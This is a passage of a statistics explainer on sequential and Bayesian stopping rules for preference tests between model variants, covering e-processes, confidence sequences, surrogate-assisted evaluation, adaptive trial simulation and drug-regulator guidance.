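If the gambler cannot borrow, no rule for when to quit makes a fair game profitable on average. A measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process. It is never negative, and its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one, no matter when data collection stops. The expected value can be below one because the game may be unfavourable. If A is actually better, for example, betting on B loses money on average.

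Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that the capital ever becomes large:

P(capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a one-sided 2.5% error rate, 1/α is 40. We can see why the inequality holds by imagining a large crowd of gamblers who each start with 1 and quit on reaching 40. Their average capital can't exceed 1. If more than one in 40 had reached 40, those gamblers' capital alone would push the average above 1, and the others couldn't bring it back down because nobody's capital is negative. The same argument applies after any number of votes, so it covers unlimited looks.

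The team can therefore declare B the winner as soon as the capital reaches 40. To test whether A is better as well, it can split the starting capital between two gamblers, one betting on B and one on A, and stop when their combined capital reaches 20. The two-sided error rate is then at most 5%.

This is Wald's test in another form. With λ = 0.1, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9, the same as in the likelihood ratio for 55% against 50%. Brannath and Fischer (2026) show more generally in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that likelihood ratios against a fully specified null hypothesis are always fair bets, and that multiplying them gives Wald's test without the lower threshold.

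In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated 100 looks at two groups that did not differ. An e-value rule with a 5% limit produced false positives in 2.2% of studies, compared with 37.6% for unadjusted p-values.

The guarantee also holds exactly for small samples, because it doesn't require vote totals to follow a normal distribution. But under the null hypothesis, each vote must be equally likely to go either way regardless of earlier votes, and correlated raters can violate this condition.

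### Ten judgments by hand

The next table shows two gamblers betting on the same ten votes, seven of which favour B. On each vote, one stakes 10% of their current capital on B and the other stakes 90% of theirs.

| Judgment | Vote | Capital with a 10% stake | Capital with a 90% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 2 | B | 1.21 | 3.61 |
| 3 | A | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 4 | B | 1.20 | 0.69 |
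| 5 | B | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 6 | A | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| 7 | B | 1.30 | 0.25 |
| 8 | A | 1.17 | 0.02 |
| 9 | B | 1.29 | 0.05 |
| 10 | B | 1.42 | 0.09 |

The cautious gambler ends with 1.42, far below the threshold of 40. With a 10% stake, reaching the threshold would take 39 votes even if all of them were for B. The reckless gambler was ahead after two votes but lost 90% of the capital at each vote for A, and seven wins in ten were not enough to recover.

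The best constant stake for these ten votes would have been 40%, which gives 2.28. The team can't use that figure, because it worked out the stake after seeing the votes. It also can't run 50 gamblers with different stakes and report whichever did best, but it can report the average of their results, because an average of fair games is also a fair game.

### Choosing the stake

The ideal stake is twice the preference margin, 2δ, which is 10% when B's true win rate is 55%. The average growth of the log of the capital is then 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, the same 0.0050 per judgment as in Wald's test. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, give a simple design formula:

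average judgments to a win ≈ ln(1/α) / growth rate

For the running example, this is 3.69/0.0050, or about 737 judgments. The next table applies the formula to three stakes.

| B's true win rate | 4% stake | 10% stake | 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,610 | capital shrinks | capital shrinks |
| 55% | 1,152 | 737 | no growth |
| 60% | 512 | 245 | 183 |

A stake that is too small delays a win, and one that is far too large can prevent it. At about twice the ideal stake, the growth rate falls to zero, and beyond that the capital tends to shrink even though B is better. If B's win rate is 52%, a gambler who stakes 20% of the capital each time has about a one in ten chance of ever reaching 40. Staking too much is a particular risk when comparing variants of one model, because the margin is often smaller than the team hopes.

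Sokolova and Sokolov found the same sensitivity in simulated drug trials with up to 200 patients per group. The ideal stake of 0.31 gave 72% power. A stake of 0.5 reduced power to 59%, and a stake of 0.1 reduced it to 12% because the capital grew too slowly to reach the threshold before the patients ran out. The test stayed valid even with a badly chosen stake, with a false positive rate below 2.5% in every case.

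When the margin is unknown, a team can use a mixture, which divides the starting capital among several gamblers. Suppose the team gives a third each to gamblers with stakes of 4%, 10% and 20%. The total reaches 40 at the latest when one of them has multiplied its share by 120, three times the growth needed by a gambler who starts with all the capital. If B's true win rate is 55%, the gambler with the 10% stake needs about 219 more judgments to grow by this extra factor of three. At a win rate of 60%, the gambler with the 20% stake needs about 55 more. Both figures are upper limits because the other gamblers' capital also counts toward the total.

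The other remedy is to adapt the stake to the votes. A simple rule is to stake (votes for B − votes for A)/(votes so far + 2) before each new vote, and to treat a negative stake as a bet on A. This rule bets nothing on the first vote and then gradually learns the margin. It gives exactly the same capital as an equal mixture of all possible win rates from 0% to 100%, namely

capital = 2ⁿ × W! × L! / (n + 1)!

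where W and L are the votes for B and for A, and n is their total. After the ten votes above, the capital is 0.78.

The adaptive rule can show that either variant is better, so its threshold is 20. If B's true win rate is 55%, the rule needs roughly 1,150 judgments on average, over 400 more than with the ideal stake. Much of the difference comes from spreading the capital over win rates such as 10% and 90%, which two variants of one model will rarely have. A team can reduce the number of judgments needed by restricting the mixture to plausible margins.

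More elaborate betting rules guarantee a minimum capital for any sequence of outcomes. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses one such rule. For votes coded as +1 and −1 with B's share at 55%, the rule's bound guarantees a capital of 40 only after about 5,400 judgments. The actual capital may grow much faster, so the bound is useful in proofs but is a poor guide to how many judgments to buy.

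### Confidence sequences

A team that stops when its estimate is precise enough needs an interval that remains valid under repeated checking. An ordinary 95% interval does not remain valid, because the 95% applies to one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a stated probability that all of them contain the true value. At 95%, the chance that any of them excludes the true win rate is at most 5%.

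The team can build a confidence sequence by betting against every possible win rate. For each candidate rate, such as 53%, it simulates a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. It rejects the rate once the gambler's capital reaches 20 units. The interval consists of the rates that remain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the team ever rejects the true win rate is at most 5%.

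For preference votes, one standard mixture of bets gives an interval that extends this far on each side of the observed share:

√[(1 + v/n) × (2 ln(1/α) + ln(1 + n/v))] / (2√n)

The team chooses the constant v in advance to make the interval narrowest near a particular sample size. With v = 125, that size is about 1,000 judgments.

| Judgments | Fixed 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
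| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±19.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.6 points |

At 1,000 judgments, the confidence sequence is about 1.5 times as wide as the fixed interval. A repeated confidence interval based on Pocock's boundary for five looks falls in between, at ±3.8 points. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of judgments, the team would need about 2,400 judgments to narrow a confidence sequence to ±3.1 points. That many extra judgments are hard to justify if the team knows it will stop at 1,000, but more reasonable if it watches the interval on a dashboard and stops when the result looks favorable.

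### The price of unlimited looks

The next table compares the e-process with the designs described earlier. All have about 90% power if B's true win rate is 55%. The e-process uses the ideal 10% stake, allows a win for either variant, and checks after every vote.

| Design | Maximum | Average if B's win rate is 50% | Average if 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size | 1,051 | 1,051 | 1,051 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 1,079 | 1,070 | 788 |
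| Pocock, five looks | 1,269 | 1,240 | 715 |
| E-process, every vote | about 1,430 | about 1,400 | about 690 |

When B is better by exactly the expected amount, the e-process is as quick as Pocock's boundary, partly because it can stop after any vote. But the team must be ready to collect 36% more judgments than in a fixed-size test, in case the variants are equal or B happens to win fewer votes than expected. A poorly chosen stake increases that number further.

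Sokolova and Sokolov provide the most direct published comparison. They simulated 50,000 trials in which 45% of treated patients and 30% of the others responded, with at most 200 patients per group and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%.

| Looks | Group sequential: power | Group sequential: average per group | E-process: power | E-process: average per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 150 | 69% | 154 |
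| 20 | 86% | 140 | 72% | 139 |

The average sizes are almost the same, but the e-process misses many more real effects by the time the trial reaches its maximum number of patients. With 20 looks, 14.1% of trials produced a win only under the group sequential rule, and 0.2% only under the e-process. The difference in power also depends on the size of the effect. With five looks, it was 8 percentage points when the treatment raised the response rate from 30% to 50%, but 29 points when the treatment raised it only to 40%.

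They also report that the advantage reverses if the team checks after every pair of patients, with power of 75% for the e-process and 10% for the group sequential rule. The 10% figure is almost certainly an error. Their O'Brien–Fleming boundary ends at a z-score of 2.145 with 20 looks, and even constant checking should raise this only to about 2.24, leaving power near 86%. The simulated rule also had a false positive rate of 4.3% instead of 2.5%, so it was miscalibrated. A likely cause is that the z-score is meaningless after one or two pairs.

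Other comparisons agree on the direction of the loss but not on its size. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) found that e-values detected strong effects about as quickly as Pocock's boundary and faster than O'Brien and Fleming's, but it notes that methods with a fixed maximum tend to have more power than open-ended ones. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* reports a much larger loss. In one example, a fixed-size test had 90% power and an e-process only 44%, and the paper says e-processes often need nearly double the sample to catch up. The 44% must partly reflect the particular e-process, because in the running example an e-process with the ideal stake has about 80% power by 1,051 judgments, when the fixed-size test has 90%.

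Part of the loss comes from the threshold of 1/α, which allows for an infinite number of looks. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice, which is true for an unlimited test. With a 10% stake, the chance that equal variants ever produce a false win for B is about 2.4%, just under the limit of 2.5%. But if the team stops for good at 1,051 judgments, the chance of a false win by then is only about 1.9%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how a team that commits to a maximum number of judgments can use a lower threshold. Here, the threshold falls from 40 to about 31, which raises power only from 80% to about 82%.

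A larger improvement requires a different kind of bet. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows that any fixed-size test can be turned into an anytime-valid test that gives the same answer at the planned end. After each vote, the team calculates the probability that the final test will declare a winner if the remaining votes are coin tosses. In the running example, multiplying this probability by 40 gives the capital of a gambler making fair bets. The capital starts at almost exactly 1 and ends at 40 if B has at least 558 of the 1,051 votes, and at zero otherwise.

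This test loses no power, but it saves few judgments by itself. Without randomising the decision, the team can stop early only when the final result is certain, and if B's true win rate is 55%, B reaches 558 votes after an average of about 1,015 judgments. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* extends this idea by making the final test slightly stricter and stopping when a win is very likely rather than certain. In typical examples, this saved about a quarter of the sample when there was a real effect. Matching the fixed-size test's power required a maximum sample size only about 2% larger.

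The drawback is that the team must fix its maximum in advance. Suppose B finishes with 557 votes, one short. The all-or-nothing gambler has lost everything and has nothing left to bet. A gambler with a constant 10% stake has a capital of 2.8 and can continue. If B's true win rate is 55%, this gambler will reach 40 after about 530 more judgments on average. However, 558 votes would have brought the first gambler to 40 and the second only to 3.5. With a 10% stake, B needs 571 votes to win at that point.

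Brannath and Fischer prove that adaptive clinical trial designs and tests based on e-values are formally equivalent, since each can be rewritten as the other. Adaptive designs usually aim to use the whole permitted error rate by the end of the trial, while e-values leave some of it unused so that evidence can continue to accumulate, and no method can do both fully. The equivalence also helps reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* says that methods based on e-values and e-processes are the only admissible ones for anytime-valid inference, meaning that any other valid method can be replaced by one at least as good. Critics of e-processes show that particular ones waste power, but the critics' own stopping rules can also be written as bets.

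Being able to continue a test is useful when the budget arrives in instalments. Suppose the first 600 judgments leave the capital at 8. A manager likes the trend and pays for more judgments, whose capital starts again at 1 and reaches 5. Multiplying the two gives 40, so B has won. This is valid even if the team hadn't planned the second batch and bought it only because the first looked promising. But both batches must test the same claim, so a team that changes the raters' instructions in between must be careful about what it concludes.

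A group sequential design is better for a team that receives five planned batches and has a firm budget. An e-process suits a team that expects unplanned looks or may want to extend the test. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest running both on the same votes, with the group sequential boundary as the main rule. The plan must then state that the team can't declare a winner from the e-process alone, because having two ways to win would raise the false positive rate.

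### Adding automated scores

Automated judgments are cheap and can make an e-process more efficient without replacing human judgments. *CELEUS* (2026) does this for a single model's average score on a fixed pool of test items. Another model first predicts a score, called a surrogate score, for every item in the pool. The evaluator then selects items one at a time, obtains the true score for each, and updates a confidence sequence until it is narrow enough.

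Each new item gives the following estimate of the average over the pool of N items:

estimate = (true scores so far + surrogate scores for the rest) / N + (new true score − its surrogate score) / (N × q)

Here q is the probability that the method selected the new item. The first part would be biased if the surrogate scores were too high or too low. The second part corrects this bias on average, because dividing by q gives more weight to items that were unlikely to be selected. The evaluator can therefore make the estimates more precise by choosing items where the surrogate is probably wrong, and the bet against each candidate average stays fair. The intervals remain valid even if the surrogate scores are bad, but they become wider.

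The guarantee holds only if scores lie within known limits, each item has one fixed true score, and the surrogate scores are final before the evaluation starts. Every remaining item must also keep some minimum chance of selection. The results apply beyond the pool only if the items are a random sample from the wider population.

*CELEUS* tested the method on three benchmarks with known answers, using six pairs of surrogate and target models. The evaluation stopped when the 95% interval was 5 percentage points wide in total.

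| Benchmark | Items in pool | Plain e-process | *CELEUS* without surrogates | *CELEUS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54% to 62% fewer labels than the plain e-process. Between 62% and 82% of that saving came from making better use of the fixed pool, which the version without surrogate scores already does. Adding the surrogate scores and using them to choose items saved a further 18% to 37%. All these savings are relative to another anytime-valid method, whereas a fixed-size interval of the same width needs at most 1,537 randomly chosen items, about half of what *CELEUS* used on its best benchmark.

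Selecting items cleverly is risky without a valid sequential guarantee. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, is an example. It uses the scores collected so far to divide the items into groups and to calculate its intervals. In a simulation in *CELEUS*, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

To apply *CELEUS* to the running example, the team could score each prompt 1 if the rater prefers B and 0 if the rater prefers A, and use a reward model's predictions as surrogate scores. The team would have to assign one rater to each prompt beforehand so that each prompt has one fixed score. Wei and colleagues found that automated scores can't predict disagreement among raters, so the savings would probably be smaller than on the benchmarks, where every item has a correct answer.

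Small prompt pools also limit how narrow the interval can get. To generalise from the pool to all prompts, *CELEUS* widens the interval by an amount that depends only on the size of the pool. For a pool of 68,221, this adds 0.6 points on each side. For a pool of 1,000, it adds 4.7 points, so the interval stays more than 9 points wide even after raters have judged every prompt. A team needs at least 3,500 prompts to get an interval 5 points wide.

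Choosing informative questions doesn't always help. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) built confidence sequences for a new model's accuracy, using earlier models' records to predict which questions the new one would get right. They found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes beat their adaptive rules. If a rule is very unlikely to select some questions, the estimate can jump when one of them comes up. The bets used to build the interval must then stay small to avoid ruin, so the interval narrows more slowly.

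## Bayesian stopping rules and adaptive trials

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that B is better than A, which is often what a manager wants to know. The tests described so far don't give this probability, but they limit how often a team would reach a wrong conclusion if it used the same procedure many times. To use Bayesian statistics, the team must say, before any votes arrive, how likely it considers each possible win rate.

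### From prior to posterior

The team expresses its starting view as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of win rates. When votes arrive, the team uses Bayes' theorem to calculate an updated distribution, called the posterior. It multiplies the prior probability of each win rate by the probability of those votes at that win rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

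For preference votes, the simplest prior is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). If W votes favor B and L favor A, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters a + W and b + L. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) interprets a and b as pseudo-counts, so the prior carries about as much information as a + b real observations.

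Suppose 110 of the first 200 judgments in the running example favor B. The next table shows the results of analyzing them under two different priors.

| Prior | Pseudo-votes | 95% of the prior lies between | Posterior | Estimated win rate | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 2.5% and 97.5% | Beta(111, 91) | 55.0% | 92% |
| Skeptical, Beta(100, 100) | 200 | 43% and 57% | Beta(210, 190) | 52.5% | 84% |

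Under the flat prior, a 95% win rate is as plausible as a 51% win rate, which is unrealistic for two versions of the same model. The skeptical prior gives a low probability to large differences. It has as much weight as the 200 real votes, so it pulls the estimate halfway from 55% to 50%. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) suggests skeptical priors for drugs that are unlikely to offer more than an incremental improvement, which is also true of most new model variants.

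### Four stopping rules

The most common Bayesian rule stops when the posterior probability that one variant is better passes a threshold, such as 97.5%. To reach that threshold after 200 votes, B needs 114 of them with a flat prior and 120 with the skeptical prior. The team can also require a difference large enough to be useful. The FDA writes the general criterion as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. If B wins 110 of 200 votes, the flat prior gives about an 80% probability that its win rate is above 52%.

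A second kind of rule uses the predictive probability, the chance that the test will succeed if it continues to its planned end. It resembles conditional power but averages over all the win rates in the posterior instead of assuming a single one. In the earlier halfway example, where B had 268 of 526 votes, conditional power was 49% or 3%, depending on the assumed win rate. The predictive probability is 9% with the flat prior and 6% with the skeptical one. ICH describes using this probability for non-binding futility stops in a trial whose final analysis is an ordinary significance test.

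The team can also stop when its credible interval is narrow enough. A 95% credible interval contains the true win rate with 95% posterior probability. If the prior is flat and the variants are closely matched, the interval narrows to plus or minus 3 percentage points after roughly 1,065 judgments, almost the same number as an ordinary confidence interval requires. For such variants, the number barely depends on how the votes split, so this rule is close to a fixed-size design.

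The last rule compares the expected loss from choosing now with the cost of more judgments. If the team releases B, it loses nothing when B is better and loses the margin when A is better. Let m be the posterior mean of B's margin and s its standard deviation. With a normal approximation, the expected loss is

s × [φ(m/s) − (m/s) × Φ(−m/s)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With the skeptical prior and 110 of 200 votes, m and s are both about 2.5 points, and the expected loss is 0.21 points.

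To compare the expected loss with the cost of more judgments, the team has to assign a dollar value to win rate. Suppose a judgment costs $1 and a point of win rate is worth $1,000. The expected loss is then about $207. More data can't be worth more than that, because even perfect knowledge would only remove this loss. If the next batch of 200 judgments cost more than $207, the team should release B immediately.

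The batch costs $200, slightly less than perfect knowledge would be worth, but 200 votes don't provide perfect knowledge. They would change the decision only if B won fewer than 90 of them, which has about a 4% chance. Averaged over all possible results, the batch reduces the expected loss by 0.024 points, or $24, so the team should still stop. If a point were worth $20,000, the same batch would be worth about $480 and the team should buy it.

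The team must do this calculation for whole batches of votes. When B leads by 20 votes, one more vote can't change the choice, so a team that looked only one vote ahead would always stop. Like Manski's approach, the rule isn't designed to limit false winners.

### Is peeking harmless for a Bayesian?

Many Bayesians say that a team may check the posterior as often as it likes and stop whenever it wants. Both premises of their argument are correct.

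The posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. Suppose one team planned to collect exactly 200 judgments, and another stopped at 200 because it liked the result. Both have 110 votes for B. If B's win rate is p, the probability of any particular sequence of those votes is p¹¹⁰ × (1 − p)⁹⁰ for both teams. The second team's decision to stop depended only on votes it had already seen, so it multiplies this probability by the same factor at every value of p, and the factor cancels in Bayes' theorem. Statisticians call this the stopping rule principle. It would not apply if the team had stopped because of complaints about B that were not recorded in the data, since those complaints are also evidence.

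The other premise is that the posterior probabilities are correct whenever the team stops, provided the prior matches how the true win rates of the team's new variants are distributed. B is then better in 95% of the comparisons that stop with a 95% posterior probability for B. Choosing when to stop doesn't change this, because the posterior already accounts for every vote that influenced the choice.

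With a flat prior and a 97.5% threshold on either side, five looks, one every 200 judgments, give a false winner about 14% of the time when p = 0.5. The rate is this high because B needs the same number of votes at each look as in the ordinary test with peeking, except at 1,000 judgments, where it needs one more.

These statements are compatible because they describe different groups of comparisons. The 14% is the share of tied comparisons that end with a winner. The 2.5% is the chance that a winner declared at a posterior probability of 97.5% is wrong. The FDA likewise notes that a Bayesian false positive is conditional on a positive conclusion, while a frequentist one is conditional on a true null hypothesis. Under a flat prior, an exact tie has zero probability and only one comparison in ten has a true win rate between 45% and 55%, so few comparisons are close enough to produce a wrong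 winner.

A team that compares variants of one model faces a very different mix. Suppose half of its new variants are exactly as good as the old one and half have a 55% win rate against it. In 100 comparisons with five looks each, the team would declare a false winner in about 7 of the 50 comparisons between equal variants, and would correctly pick the new variant in about 46 of the other 50. About 13% of the declared winners would be wrong, although under a flat prior the posterior probability of error is 2.5% or less each time. With a single look at 1,000 judgments, about 5% would be wrong.

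Peeking makes a bad prior more harmful because it ends tests early, when the prior matters most. If Beta(100, 100) correctly describes the team's variants, a variant that wins 114 of 200 votes has a 92% chance of being better, while a flat prior gives 97.5%. At 1,000 judgments, where 532 votes are needed, the correct figure is 97%, close to the flat prior's 98%.

A team that thinks an exact tie between the variants is plausible can include it in the prior. If the prior gives a tie a 50% chance and spreads the remaining probability over win rates as Beta(100, 100), the chance of a tie is still 35% after one variant wins 114 of 200 votes. If the prior spreads the remaining probability evenly over all win rates, the chance is 61%.

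This version of the analysis uses a Bayes factor, the probability of the votes if the variants differ divided by their probability if they are tied. With a uniform prior over win rates, the Bayes factor equals the capital of the adaptive gambler in the previous section. Stopping only when it reaches 20 keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, no matter how many times the results are checked. A Bayesian rule can therefore provide frequentist error control, but a threshold on the probability that B is better doesn't do so automatically.

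### De Heide and Grünwald's objection

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended the Bayesian position in *Optional stopping: No problem for Bayesians* (2014). He simulated experiments with true effects drawn from the prior and found that the posterior odds matched how often each hypothesis was true, even when the simulated researcher stopped early. Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald replied in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2021). They varied and extended his simulations and found that the match can fail when researchers use default or pragmatic priors, as most do in practice.

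They also showed that the problem ranges from nonexistent to severe, depending on the type of prior. The severe cases involve default priors that depend on the experiment's design, such as the popular Jeffreys prior. For a fixed number of votes, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), but if the team plans to continue until B has 100 votes, the same formula gives a different prior. The posterior then depends on the stopping rule, so the first premise also fails.

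Bayesians usually reply that a bad prior gives bad answers even with a fixed sample, so the remedy is a better prior, not a penalty for interim looks. Ji cites the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works given the data, and that tying Bayesian decisions to long-run error rates causes confusion. A reader commenting on Witold (2026), *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, a post on a statistics blog, goes further and says that the null hypothesis is always false, so its error rate is zero.

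The last argument is weak because a near-tie causes almost the same problem. If B's true win rate is 50.2%, a team that looks five times with the flat prior will still declare a winner about 14% of the time, and in roughly 40% of those cases it will pick A, the slightly worse variant. Picking A does little harm if the team only wants to choose a variant, but it matters if the team then studies why A is better.

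The reply about bad priors is correct in principle, but the team needs a prior it can defend. A developer with records of 50 earlier comparisons can check how large the true margins tend to be and choose a prior to match, whereas a software package's default prior may not match them. Patra and Jha summarise the Bayesian guarantee as coherence given the prior, which is only as good as the prior and the model. Outsiders who don't share the team's prior have good reason to ask for an error rate too.

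### Simulating an adaptive trial before it starts

Medical researchers often combine the two approaches by using Bayesian calculations to guide a trial and adjusting the thresholds until the false positive rate is acceptable. This is common in adaptive trials, which ICH defines as trials with changes planned in advance and based on interim data. These changes include stopping early, dropping a dose, enlarging the sample and assigning more patients to one treatment.

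With several adaptations in one trial, no simple formula gives the error rate, so the researchers simulate the trial many times. For a preference test, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write down the prior, the looks, the threshold and the maximum number of judgments.
2. Generate thousands of tests with p = 0.5 and count how many produce a winner, which gives the false positive rate.
3. Generate thousands more with p = 0.55 and count the wins for B, which gives the power.
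4. Change the threshold or another part of the design, and repeat until both rates are acceptable.

With five looks and a flat prior, raising the threshold from 97.5% to 99.2% lowers the false positive rate from 14% to about 5%. The team can instead keep the 97.5% threshold and use a more skeptical prior. The FDA mentions this option, explaining that skepticism counterbalances random highs and lows early in the trial. Here, a Beta(135, 135) prior, worth about 270 votes, also lowers the rate to about 5%.

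| Judgments so far | Votes B needs: flat prior, 97.5% | Flat prior, 99.2% | Beta(135, 135), 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 114 | 118 | 122 |
| 400 | 220 | 225 | 226 |
| 600 | 325 | 330 | 329 |
| 800 | 428 | 435 | 433 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 539 | 535 |
| False positive rate | about 14% | about 5% | about 5% |

The adjusted rules closely resemble the classic group sequential boundaries. A flat prior with a constant threshold requires the same z-score at every look, which is Pocock's boundary. With a skeptical prior worth k votes and a 97.5% threshold, B needs a lead of about 1.96 × √(n + k) votes after n judgments. When k is large, this lead hardly changes during the test, as with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary.

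Ji says that Bayesian designs avoid the "heavy multiplicity penalties" of group sequential ones. In this example, the penalty remains, as a higher threshold or a stronger prior. Ji also reports that well-calibrated Bayesian designs have error rates and power similar to those of group sequential designs, often with favorable average sample sizes. This second claim fits the table better, because rules that require nearly the same votes must perform nearly the same.

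If the true false positive rate is 5%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated tests could easily fall anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%. With 100,000, the range narrows to about 4.9% to 5.1%. ICH suggests at least 100,000 simulations for estimating the false positive rate and says fewer may be enough for power. It also recommends simulating a well-understood design, such as a group sequential one, for comparison, and describing a few individual simulated trials to show readers how the rules behave.

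Simulations cover only the conditions the team thinks to include. ICH warns that even in simple trials, no one can simulate every situation in which the treatment has no benefit. In a preference test, the votes might come from 20 raters or 500, who might agree closely or hardly at all. A threshold tuned on independent coin tosses may fail if the real votes are correlated, so the team should repeat the simulations with data that resemble its own.

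### Shifting allocation toward the better variant

Some adaptive trials assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better. One common method, Thompson sampling, gives each treatment a share of new patients equal to the current posterior probability that it is best. Fewer patients then receive the inferior treatment.

Adaptive allocation is relevant if each user sees one answer and marks it good or bad, or if the team has many variants to choose from. It can't shift judgments between A and B in a side-by-side preference test, because every judgment includes both.

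Uneven allocation makes a comparison of two variants less precise. If 80% of users see B, the team needs about 56% more ratings than with an even split to reach the same precision. This may be worthwhile if the users are real customers, since fewer of them get worse answers. Paid raters lose nothing by reading a poor answer, so an even split is usually better with them.

Shifting allocation can also create a false difference when ratings change over time. Suppose A and B are equally good, and users approve of 60% of answers in the first week and 70% in the second. In the first week, each variant gets 500 ratings. B happens to be ahead, so the team gives it 800 of the next 1,000. Over both weeks, users approve of 66.2% of B's answers and 62.9% of A's, only because more of B's ratings came from the second week. Comparing the variants separately within each week removes this error.

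Drug trials have a similar problem when they compare patients from different periods. The FDA gives the example of GBM AGILE, which tests several treatments for the brain cancer glioblastoma. Its analysis uses a Bayesian model meant to account for changes in outcomes over time, so it can include control patients who enrolled earlier.

### What drug regulators accept

The FDA draft is the most detailed official account of how to set a Bayesian threshold. It mostly covers trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis, and it describes three ways to choose a and c in the criterion Pr(d > a) > c.

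**Calibration to the false positive rate.** The sponsor sets a to zero for a trial meant to show superiority, then chooses c to keep the overall one-sided false positive rate at a level such as 2.5%. The 99.2% threshold in the last table is an example. FDA considers this approach suitable when the sponsor uses Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design, or when the prior contains no outside information.

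If the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, a 98% posterior probability of benefit means a 2% probability of no benefit. The sponsor and FDA can then decide whether 2% is small enough for the disease in question, without giving special weight to a test with p = 0.5.

The stopping threshold can also reflect the consequences of each mistake, such as approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one. One version minimises expected loss, as in the rule that compared the $200 cost of a batch of judgments with its $24 benefit.

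If the FDA and the sponsor agree not to calibrate the design to the false positive rate, they judge it by other measures. One is Bayesian power, the probability of success averaged over a prior. The fixed-size test in the running example has 90% power at a win rate of 55%, but only a 43% chance of declaring any winner if win rates follow a Beta(100, 100) prior. Another measure is the share of positive conclusions that are correct.

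The FDA also distinguishes the analysis prior, which the final analysis uses, from the design prior, which generates the true effects in simulations. Testing one analysis prior against several design priors shows how much harm a wrong prior would do. The earlier calculation, in which a flat prior gave 97.5% when the correct figure was 92%, is a check of this kind.

Witold welcomes the option not to calibrate but notes that the passage on decision theory is only one paragraph, and doubts that anyone could confidently design a trial from it. A reader adds that the sponsor and FDA would have to agree on priors and on the value of each outcome, which is essentially new for drug trials. This is easier for a model developer, which chooses the prior, makes the decision and bears the losses itself.

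None of this guidance is final yet, as far as the public record shows. The FDA announced its draft on January 12, 2026, and asked for comments by March 13. Clinical Leader's newsletter *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still called it a draft on June 5. ICH's E20 guideline has been a draft since June 2025, and Patra and Jha, whose review runs to October 2026, still describe it as one.

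The two drafts also differ in their support for Bayesian methods. ICH says its section on them is "not fully harmonized" and that their broad use may not be justified in every situation. It wants the design to control the chance of a false positive even in trials that borrow outside evidence through the prior. On its page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, asks for further examples of where Bayesian methods would be useful. According to a comment on Witold's post, EMA treats them as needing special justification and plans to finish its own paper on them in June 2028.

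### optstop

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released a Bayesian stopping tool called optstop, which Pilditch (2026) describes in *Knowing When to Stop*. The tool measures a model's score on test items, such as exam questions or writing tasks, and doesn't collect human preferences. Each trial is one answer from the model to one item.

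optstop stops when the credible interval for the score is narrow enough. By default it uses a 97% interval, and the experiments set the target width at 5 percentage points. The tool applies such a limit both to single items, which the model answers several times, and to the whole set. If the interval stops shrinking before it reaches the target, a second rule can end the test anyway. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, because a rare success may be important for safety and easy to miss.

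Pilditch tested nine settings, combining three types of score (right or wrong, graded categories, and continuous) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten answers per item, or roughly 2,000 trials. Pilditch ran every trial but recorded where optstop would have stopped.

| Type of score | Average share of trials removed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 73% | 59% to 84% |
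| Graded categories | 75% | 57% to 92% |
| Continuous | 95% | 93% to 97% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the score at the stopping point differed from the full score by an average of 0.006, and by 0.022 in the worst setting. Stopping early therefore barely changed the results of these tests. The scores could still differ from the model's true ability by more than 0.006, because the shortened and full tests use the same items and share their early trials. The savings depend on the starting plan of ten answers per item, and Pilditch notes that smaller tests would leave less to cut.

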